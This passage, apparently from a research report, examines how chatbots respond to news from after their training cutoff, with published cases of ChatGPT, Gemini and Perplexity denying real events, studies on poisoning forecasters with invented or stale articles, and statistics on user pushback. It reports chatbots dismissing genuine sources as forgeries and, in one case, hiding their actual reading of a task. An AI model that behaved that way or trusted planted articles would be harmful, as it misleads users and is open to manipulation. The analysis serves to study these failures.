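Some models also seem not to hedge about past events they can't remember. Yang and colleagues tested whether models recalled the results of 100 Kalshi events from before the models' cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout claimed to recognise events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was false. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. The models could have learned about all these events, so the experiment doesn't show how they treat events after the cutoff.

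An experiment by Lu comes closest to directly testing whether models hedge because a question is worded as being about the future. Lu asked each model to write a scene, rather than a forecast, in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome on the day the question resolved. If future wording causes hedging, this should have made the models bolder, but both Claude Sonnet models became much more cautious, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Most models also became less accurate, and o3's Brier score rose from 0.135 to 0.199. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the prompt changed much more than the date. It also asked for fiction and insisted that the forecasters were never wrong.

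Wording affects what a model claims to know, and GPT-5's claims changed when Qian and colleagues told it to assume an earlier date. None of these studies asked about the same event as both future and past and compared the model's confidence. Researchers could do this for events after the training cutoff by asking "Who will win?" and "Who won?" about the same two candidates. Because the model would have equally little information about the outcome in both cases, any rise in confidence from the first question to the second would come from the wording.

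## Chatbots that told users a real event had not happened

Nobody has run the "Who will win?" and "Who won?" comparison, but several people have published conversations in which a chatbot told them they were wrong about something recent. These reports don't include probabilities, so the wording of the answers is the only evidence of the models' confidence.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account. When he told Gemini that the year was 2025, it answered that he was trying to trick it. It called the articles and images he showed it fake, arguing that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and citing small details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs of AI generation. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the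 search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini searched the web and accepted the date. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025), the model's training data ran only through 2024.

Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation), which would explain some of the confusion. But the review also quotes Alice Blair, who saw similar behaviour when the system prompt gave the correct date. She had asked Gemini to edit a newsletter about recent AI news, and she read in the summary of its reasoning that Google displays that Gemini had treated the newsletter as fiction set in the future, partly because it mentioned GPT-5. Gemini's edits gave no hint of this. Another user reported that Gemini sometimes doubted the date even after searching the web.

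Gemini 3 also rarely declines to answer. According to the review, it got 53% of AA-Omniscience questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88% on the rest, so it was wrong on about 41% of all questions and declined only about 6%.

Other Google products behaved the same way when they lacked search. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, users report that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in the web app but gave the year as 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One reply explains that the web app gives the model search and other tools. Another user played along until Gemini accepted that his information came from 2025 but still gave the date as April 2024. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026), a user describes a coding agent that gave invented links and then answered that 2026 was in the future. The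 ordinary Gemini app gave the same user current, working links.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) of the Associated Press had published a report by 8:35 a.m. Eastern time that day. Hours after the raid, Brian Barrett of Wired asked several chatbots about it. The Columbia Journalism Review recounts his test in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

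In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered a question about a real event with "That didn't happen." It blamed the supposed confusion on headlines, social media and a mix-up between sanctions and military action. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question, and that sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

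Perplexity's answer was that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025", a qualifier that CJR points out made it technically accurate. The qualifier also meant that the answer might be out of date, yet Perplexity told Barrett that something had misled him.

Barrett's chatbots rejected the premise of a question before they had said anything about Maduro, so the extra confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in models' own answers can't explain the denials. Many models abstained in the quiz by Pęzik and colleagues, but these chatbots did not. Most questions in that quiz had no older answer for a model to give, whereas the chatbots had one about Maduro, because he had been president throughout the period their training data covered.

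Two days later the Indian news outlet Republic World put the same questions to four chatbots. Its article *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) reports that Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT cited news reports of it but presented them as speculative. When asked whether the capture was legal, it called the event fictitious and said Donald Trump was not the sitting president. It admitted the error only after the reporter corrected it.

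The training cutoff can't fully explain that last mistake. Republic World gives the cutoff of GPT-5.2, the latest model at the time, as 31 August 2025, and Trump had taken office that January. Perhaps an older model produced the answer, or the much larger amount of text from before 2025 outweighed the newer text.

### Why a chatbot with search may not use it

Wired said the wrong answers were expected because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. CJR disagrees, because when its researchers gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so CJR concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

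Searching is expensive and slow, so companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need it, and they don't disclose how the routing works. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computation on the answer. A true report of an extraordinary event can apparently look suspicious enough to get a reply that uses less computation and is more out of date. CJR calls the failure to search a product defect, because the companies advertise up-to-date answers.

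One repeated prompt is weak evidence for CJR's explanation. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, got correct answers within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem. He offers no evidence of a patch, and he would have seen the same result if his second try had happened to trigger a search. Republic World's test favours CJR's explanation, however, because ChatGPT used news reports to answer one question but not another on the same day. The cutoff and routing explanations are also compatible, since the cutoff explains why ChatGPT lacked the fact and routing explains why it didn't look it up.

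If the decision to search depends on the model's confidence, that decision will be wrong most often for facts that have changed. For example, the model won't search if it is confident that Maduro is still president. Elbadry and colleagues found that uncertainty signals barely distinguished changed facts from unchanged ones.

A small test from September 2026 fits this account. In Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* (2026), Amanda Caswell asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions about recent news. All three correctly answered who had won the 2026 World Cup and what Apple had added to Siri in iOS 27. The other three questions, about the newest iPhone, the newest Claude model and whether Google Home works with other companies' AI, had older answers that were once correct. The chatbots got 5 of these 9 answers right. Claude missed all three questions, although it had search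 enabled, and Gemini missed one. The test is too small to compare the products, and nobody disputed the answers, but all the errors were on questions where a model could have given an outdated answer from memory.

### Arguing over many turns

The most detailed record of such an argument is *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a self-published post from April 2026 on the blog In That Howling Infinite. It reproduces a long conversation with ChatGPT that no one has independently verified.

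The blogger objected when ChatGPT said that Maduro was still in charge. He listed CNN, NPR, Al Jazeera and other sources, then pasted in a BBC article, an AP article and the text of Trump's State of the Union address, which described the raid. ChatGPT classified each one as a fabrication. It cited missing spaces in the BBC byline, which copying from a web page could easily produce. It also treated both too little and too much detail as signs of forgery, which would let it reject any document. It objected that the BBC article was too thin on reactions from other countries and that the speech contained too many momentous events.

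When the blogger relayed criticism from Claude, ChatGPT agreed that it should have said it was unaware of the event and that a recent claim would need checking. The same message denied the capture again. ChatGPT partly conceded only when he brought up news of a soldier who had bet on the raid, a story it accepted as probably real. When he told it to look into the capture itself, it replied that Maduro appeared to be in US custody, though it still called the details murky.

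ChatGPT's main argument was that the capture of a president would leave an enormous trail, and that it saw none. This is good reasoning about events before the cutoff and worthless for events after it. Let "silence" mean that the training text doesn't mention the event. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{happened} \mid \text{silence})}{P(\text{didn't} \mid \text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{happened})}{P(\text{didn't})} \times \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{happened})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{didn't})}$$

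Suppose a user's report makes it as likely as not that a president has been captured. If the reported date is before the training cutoff, the chance that the training text would miss such an event might be one in a thousand, so finding no mention of it lowers the odds from 1:1 to 1:1,000. If the date is after the cutoff, the text wouldn't mention the capture whether or not it happened, so the odds stay at 1:1. A model that doesn't account for the cutoff will be most confident when it denies the biggest events, because it would expect those to have left the most text.

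*ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* (2026), by Abe Gurko, who posts as abewontbesilent, describes a similar argument about New York's mayor. While editing his article, ChatGPT insisted that the mayor was Eric Adams, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on 1 January. It eventually conceded, but made the same wrong correction when Gurko showed it a finished version of the article. A reader who asked ChatGPT who the mayor was says that it also answered Adams at first, then corrected itself when told to search.

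All these denials began with something that had once been true, and the models then generated reasons to dismiss whatever contradicted it. Search led to the correction for Karpathy, CJR and Gurko's reader. Gurko himself got a concession by arguing with the model, but the concession didn't last.

Reports like these show that the failure happens and what the chatbots' arguments look like. They can't show how often it happens, because people publish the conversations that surprise them, not the ones where the chatbot accepted the news or looked it up. Even the planned tests tried only a few questions on each product. Estimating a rate would take a sample of ordinary conversations, including those that nobody posted.

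### When the event is invented

Some doubt is reasonable, because users also bring chatbots false news. A month before the argument about Maduro, the same blogger had asked ChatGPT about a Facebook claim that Japan was banning Israeli tourists. ChatGPT called the claim false and was probably right, but one of its reasons was the outdated belief that Sanae Takaichi was not Japan's prime minister. She had taken office the previous October.

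False material also circulates about real events. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) used a watermark detector to show that Google's AI tools had produced some of the viral pictures, and PolitiFact found more AI-made images and clips of the aftermath. A chatbot would have been right to reject the AI-made pictures as fake, but wrong to conclude that the capture had not happened.

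*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that judged videos by their content alone and was too sceptical of unusual but genuine events. It correctly rejected a video claiming that an asteroid had hit the moon, partly because such an event would be major news. ChatGPT made the same argument about Maduro, but here it led to the right answer. The system then searched for reports of an impact and found none. A lack of reports is good evidence when the search is current, because the search would almost certainly turn up an event of that size.

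A model without search can still use general knowledge to reject some false claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* had a model assess 800 invented claims about eight events after its cutoff and state its basis for each verdict. The model reported no reliable basis for 55% to 63% of the claims about four of the events, including the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse. The share was 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum, because older conspiracy theories about the forum had made many of the claims recognisable. These figures rely on the model's own account of its reasons, and because every claim was false, they don't show how it would treat a surprising true one.

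Studies disagree about how well models fact-check claims from after their training cutoff. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found GPT-4o more accurate on these claims (80.5%) than on earlier ones (72.6%), and suggests that models may judge claims by their style and level of detail. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that performance fell sharply on later claims. The mix of true and false claims could explain some of the difference, since a model that rejects anything unfamiliar will score well when most new claims are false.

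Systems that accept whatever they find have been easier to measure. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) gave forecasting systems an invented news article about an event after the model's cutoff. The systems gave the invented event as the reason for their forecast in 77% to 95% of cases, depending on the system, and questioned it in their written reasoning in only 4% to 6%. Shown an article by itself, the model couldn't tell invented news from real news. Discarding every article it flagged as fabricated would also have removed a third or more of the forecaster's real news.

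Several articles that agree can be even more persuasive. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) asked a forecaster whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025. The forecaster gave a 15% chance at first, and 95% after reading five invented articles about shortfalls in Tether's reserves. The market price implied 9%, and Tether did not become insolvent. Across the test questions, such articles flipped 74% of the eligible forecasts. Accepting news only from approved publishers cut this to 14%, but it rose to 77% when the attackers put an approved publisher's name on their articles.

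The forecaster in those tests was weak even without invented news, with a Brier score of 0.250, the same as a constant forecast of 50%. Still, the result with false publisher names partly justifies ChatGPT's questioning of the pasted BBC and AP articles, because a name at the top of a text proves little. Asking the blogger for a link was fair, but looking up the story would have been better.

Denying real events and accepting false ones are both failures of calibration. Suppose that 80% of the surprising recent events users mention are real. A model that denies all of them with 95% confidence is right 20% of the time, so its overconfidence gap is 75 points. A model that accepts them all with the same confidence has a gap of 15 points. If only 20% are real, the two gaps are reversed. A model that can't check whether an event happened should give it a probability close to the share of such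 events that are real, but nobody has measured that share.

Searching can also return old pages. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents led models to change answers they got right without them. For 50 recommendations that had later changed, each model saw the same old evidence twice, once with a current date before the change and once with a current date after it. The date alone made little difference to how the models used the evidence. When the text stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters switched answers correctly between the two dates in all 50 cases. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did so in 47 cases when the end date was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. If this carries over to conversation, a user correcting a chatbot would do better to write that Maduro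 was in power until 3 January 2026 than to paste in a newer article and rely on its date.

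## What users dispute in recorded conversations

People publish arguments about Maduro or the year 2025 because those arguments are unusual. Researchers study what users ordinarily dispute in logs of real conversations, mostly from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare and test models. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, and is closer to everyday use.

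### How often users object

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one user message. They dropped the offensive and non-English ones, which left 223. In 77 of these they found 101 messages that commented on the model's previous answer:

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
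| Asks for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Tells the model it was wrong and how to fix it | 18 |
| Tells the model it was wrong, without a correction | 13 |
| Praises or confirms the answer | 9 |

Only the 31 messages that told the model it was wrong are clearly disputes, so at most 14% of these conversations contained one. About a third of the million conversations had more than one user message, so if the sample is typical, at most 5% of all conversations contain a dispute. Some of the 31 probably weren't about facts, since the example given of a correction, "No, I wanted...", is a complaint about a misread request.

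Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from both collections and found feedback in more than half of those messages. Their definition of feedback is broad and includes requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Their figures are also inconsistent. The counts by turn add up to feedback in 83% of messages, but the scores from one of their detection tests are consistent only if about three quarters of messages contained none.

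Neither study breaks the feedback down by topic. The closest evidence is a set of scores that Liu and colleagues gave to the prompts. In LMSYS, prompts that drew negative feedback scored 0.24 for needing domain knowledge, compared with 0.35 for random prompts. In WildChat the scores were 0.38 and 0.39. If users mostly objected to answers on specialist subjects, one would expect the prompts that drew negative feedback to score higher. But specialist subjects aren't the same as rare or recent ones, and the detector used to select the prompts was unreliable. In a test against human labels, only 30% of the messages it marked as negative really were, which would hide much of any real difference.

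There is also weak evidence in the logs that few users asked about events after the training cutoff. Liu and colleagues classed about 2.5% of LMSYS responses and fewer than 1% of WildChat responses as refusals, whereas many models declined a large share of the questions in the quizzes on recent events. But the models in these chats may have answered such questions anyway, or an "I don't know" may not have counted as a refusal.

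Users don't comment on many of the errors chatbots make. For comparison, Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a collection of chats with a 2019 chatbot. In a sample of 100 conversations, annotators marked 48 errors, but only 11 messages contained feedback, so users commented on fewer than a quarter of the errors.

### What the feedback is about

Liu and colleagues call user feedback "noisy as a learning signal". They had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint or from scratch. A scoring model scored the rewrite that used the complaint higher in 48% of LMSYS pairs and 44% of WildChat pairs, even when it was also shown the complaint.

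Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute this reading. They had two models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. With the feedback, the share of revisions that fixed the problem rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. They think the scoring models are at fault. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong judge model preferred it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. (These figures are approximate, because on real conversations the automatic check for a fix agreed only weakly with human annotators.)

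In the 2026 study, a model judged that 47.9% of the negative feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest reflected one user's wishes, as when somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Such a complaint doesn't show that the answer was wrong, so counts of negative feedback overstate how often users dispute facts.

The other consequence is that a model used to decide who was right will side with the chatbot too often against a user who knows better if both models lack the same rare or recent facts. On deliberately corrupted answers, a judge model picked the corrected version 87.7% of the time when it could have repaired the error unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it needed the feedback to do so.

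### Objections to right and wrong answers

The selection formula from earlier in the report calculates accuracy after an objection from accuracy before it. It requires one number from real users, $k$, how many times as often they object to wrong answers as to right ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides figures for calculating $k$.

Huang searched WildChat conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 for replies in which the assistant took a stance on a position the user had stated as their own. A text-ranking program picked out likely cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the stance without seeing how the user responded. This gave 868 replies that challenged the user's position and 953 that endorsed it, one from each conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol then read each user's next message in isolation and counted it as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected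 the reply, or insisted on their own position. A language model also rated whether the assistant's stance was correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 repeated that rating on 150 of the challenges.

The table gives the share of replying users who pushed back. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, and the ranges are approximate.

| Assistant's stance | Judged correct | Judged incorrect | Ratio ($k$) | 95% range |
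|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| Challenge, second judge | 13.8% | 26.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| Endorsement | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |

Users seem to object somewhat more often when the model is wrong, but the difference is small and uncertain. The second judge's figures are based on only 11 users who objected to a correct challenge and 17 who objected to an incorrect one.

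The model's stance had a larger effect. Users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. In Huang's data, an objection is therefore better evidence that the model contradicted the user than that the model is wrong. In one conversation, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, because crossing the edge takes forever while the hole evaporates in finite time. The assistant agreed with a supporting point, which the judge rated incorrect, and the user simply restated the argument.

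### How far to trust these ratios

Errors by the judges probably make $k$ look too small. The two judges agreed moderately on correctness (Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If a quarter of the challenges were really wrong and each judge independently mislabelled 12% of them, agreement would be about what was observed, and a true ratio of 2 would be measured as 1.6. A measured ratio of 1.2 would correspond to a true ratio of about 1.4. The distortion is larger if judges share the chatbot's mistakes.

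The judge of pushback also misses many disagreements, finding only about 45% of those in a public labelled set. This lowers the pushback rates but leaves $k$ unchanged, provided the judge misses objections to right and wrong answers equally often. The data may also miss disagreement from users who left the conversation without objecting, and users left somewhat more often after a challenge.

Huang selected unusually clear challenges, the top 0.6% by the ranking program. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8–10% of users pushed back. Huang also had not planned the comparison by correctness. "Incorrect" often meant that the assistant's objection or refusal was unwarranted, rather than that it got a fact wrong.

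The largest limitation is that all these disputes are over the user's own position. Someone who asks when a village held its last election, gets a date and replies "that's wrong" would not be in the sample unless they had first stated a view. People who have stated a view may defend it whether or not it is true, which would push $k$ towards 1. People who just asked a question may object only when they have a specific reason, so for them $k$ could be much higher. Huang's figures don't show whether it is, and they don't separate recent or obscure subjects from familiar ones.

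### What an objection is worth

The report's opening example assumed that users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones. The table compares that ratio with the ratios from Huang's two judges.

| Chance of being right before the objection | After, if $k=1.2$ | After, if $k=1.9$ | After, if $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 91% | 86% |
| 80% | 77% | 68% | 57% |
| 60% | 56% | 44% | 33% |

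If a user objects without offering a correction or a source, the answer is still more likely right than wrong as long as its chance of being right was above $k/(1+k)$ before the objection. This threshold is 55% at $k=1.2$, 66% at $k=1.9$ and 75% at $k=3$. With the ratios from WildChat, a well-calibrated model should seldom drop an answer just because a user objects. When an objection includes a correction or a source, that content is also evidence.

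Tests with invented users can make $k$ look higher or lower than it is. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,310 short conversations in which a template such as "That's completely false" follows the model's answer. The objection came whether or not the answer was right, so it contained no information about correctness and $k$ was 1 by design. The 14 models still abandoned their original claim in 15% of responses, with rates from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

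Huang found the opposite problem when GPT-6 Luna played the user. The model pushed back on 21.1% of correct challenges and 48.8% of incorrect ones, a ratio ($k$) of 2.3. A developer who tuned a chatbot against this simulated user would teach it to take objections too seriously. An objection lowers an answer's chance of being right from 80% to 63% if $k$ is 2.3, but only to 77% if $k$ is 1.2.

The value of $k$ also affects how overconfident a model looks on disputed answers. In the earlier example, with a 90/10 mix of common and unfamiliar questions, the overall gap was zero, but the gap among disputed answers is 2 points at $k=1.2$ and 8 points at $k=1.9$. With a 50/50 mix, these gaps are 16 and 26 points. So for the same model and users, the mix of questions affects the gap more than $k$ does.

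### Answers that users flagged as false

OpenAI has a more direct record of factual disputes, because ChatGPT users can flag a conversation as containing a factual error. It tests new models on these conversations, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as especially prone to hallucination and not representative of ordinary traffic. The results below come from that document, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of GPT-5.4, and a report by The Verge (2026) on GPT-5.5 Instant.

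| New model | Compared with | Change on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Earlier models | Hallucinations down 22.5% with web access, 9.6% without |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, responses 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims "23% more likely to be factually correct", responses with an error 3% less often |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Inaccurate claims down 37.3% |

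These are all relative changes, so a fall of a third could be from 30% to 20% or from 3% to 2%. They don't show how much harder flagged conversations are than ordinary ones.

For ordinary traffic, absolute figures are available for older models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart, covers four of them:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
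|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The GPT-5.5 result might give a minimum error rate for GPT-5.4 in flagged conversations, depending on what OpenAI meant. If GPT-5.5's claims are 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, then at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct (1/1.23) and at least 19% were false, about four times the rate for GPT-5's thinking version on ordinary traffic. But OpenAI may well have meant that GPT-5.5 makes 23% fewer false claims, and neither model's error rate can be calculated from that.

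The two GPT-5.4 figures don't settle it either. Suppose a response contains $n$ claims and each is false with probability $f$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

GPT-5.4's share of false claims was 33% lower than GPT-5.2's, and its share of responses containing an error was 18% lower. If both models make eight claims per response and errors are independent, these figures imply that about 20% of GPT-5.2's claims were false and 83% of its responses contained an error. The same figures also fit very rare errors if GPT-5.4 makes about 22% more claims per response. OpenAI gives this second kind of explanation for GPT-5.5, which makes more claims than GPT-5.4. Errors aren't independent in practice, so the 83% isn't an estimate and only illustrates how different the error rates that fit these figures can be.

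Testing on old complaints also favors new models, much as SimpleQA's filter lowered the scores of models related to those used for screening. If two equally accurate models share half of their errors, and the older one repeats every mistake that users flagged, the newer one will appear to make half as many errors.

On conversations that users had flagged, GPT-5.3 Instant improved by 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without it. Web access made less difference on questions about medicine, law and finance, where the improvements were 26.8% and 19.7%. This may be because more of the flagged errors concerned facts that a model has to look up because they are rare or recent. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI had improved how the model uses search results in everyday conversations.

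Users flag answers they believe are wrong, and some of those users will be mistaken. The share of justified flags would give the accuracy of disputed answers directly, without estimating $k$. OpenAI is well placed to measure that share, but these results don't include it.

### Which errors users can notice

One argument holds that disputes should concentrate on recent and personal matters, because users often know about these at first hand and models often lack the information. Someone who has read the morning's news can see that a chatbot has named the wrong mayor, as Gurko did while editing his own article. People also know their employer, their street and what they did last week, and almost none of this is in any training data. On such questions the model is often wrong, the user notices, and the objection is usually justified, so $k$ is high.

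The opposing argument is that users miss most errors on obscure facts. Someone who asks where a little-known basketball player was born presumably doesn't know, so if the chatbot names a famous city, as GPT-3.5 often did, the answer looks plausible and the user doesn't dispute it. The few objections users do make would be little better than guesses, so $k$ would be close to 1.

The two arguments conflict only if we treat rare and recent questions as a single group. This invented example assumes both are true. Accuracy is 93% on common questions and 53% on unfamiliar ones, as in the earlier example, but the unfamiliar questions are split equally between recent events and obscure facts. Users dispute 4% of right answers in every group. They dispute 8% of wrong answers to common questions, 40% of wrong answers about recent events and 4% of wrong answers about obscure facts.

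| | Common | Recent | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 630 | 235 | 235 |
| Disputed answers | 385 | 105 | 20 |
| Share of disputed answers that were right | 87% | 10% | 53% |

Recent events and obscure facts each make up 5% of the questions, but recent events account for 21% of the disputes and obscure facts for 4%. Users dispute only 9 of the 235 wrong answers about obscure facts, so a developer who looked only at disputes would conclude that the model handles obscure facts well. With the earlier confidence levels of 90% and 80%, the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero overall and 18 points among disputed answers, mostly because of recent events.

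Even here, three quarters of the disputes concern common questions, because people ask so many of them. At the ratios from Huang's study, if a tenth of all questions were unfamiliar, they would account for half of all disputes only if users were about seven to eight times as likely to dispute an answer to an unfamiliar question, right or wrong, as they are for a common one. That is possible for news that a chatbot flatly denies, but seems unlikely for unfamiliar questions in general.

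Both arguments have exceptions. Many people who ask about an obscure subject know it well, such as a historian checking a footnote or someone asking about their home village. Chatbot Arena's users came to test models, so they probably asked many questions whose answers they already knew. People can also catch an obscure error indirectly, when they can't buy a toy the chatbot invented or find an article it cited. Users can be wrong about recent events, and some bring chatbots false news. A chatbot that searches the web for news will also make fewer of the errors users notice most easily.

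The four studies that draw on chat logs can't settle the matter, because none of them labels disputes by how recent or rare the subject was. WildChat's conversations span more than two years, so a researcher could add those labels by comparing each event's date with the cutoff of the model that answered, and by using page counts, as Ni and colleagues did, to measure how well known each subject is. People with access to current sources would have to decide who was right, since a judge model may be missing the same facts as the chatbot. The researcher would also need far more disputes than Huang collected. About 175 users pushed back after a challenge, and if 13% of those disputes concerned unfamiliar subjects, only about 23 would be available for estimating $k$ on the questions where it matters most.
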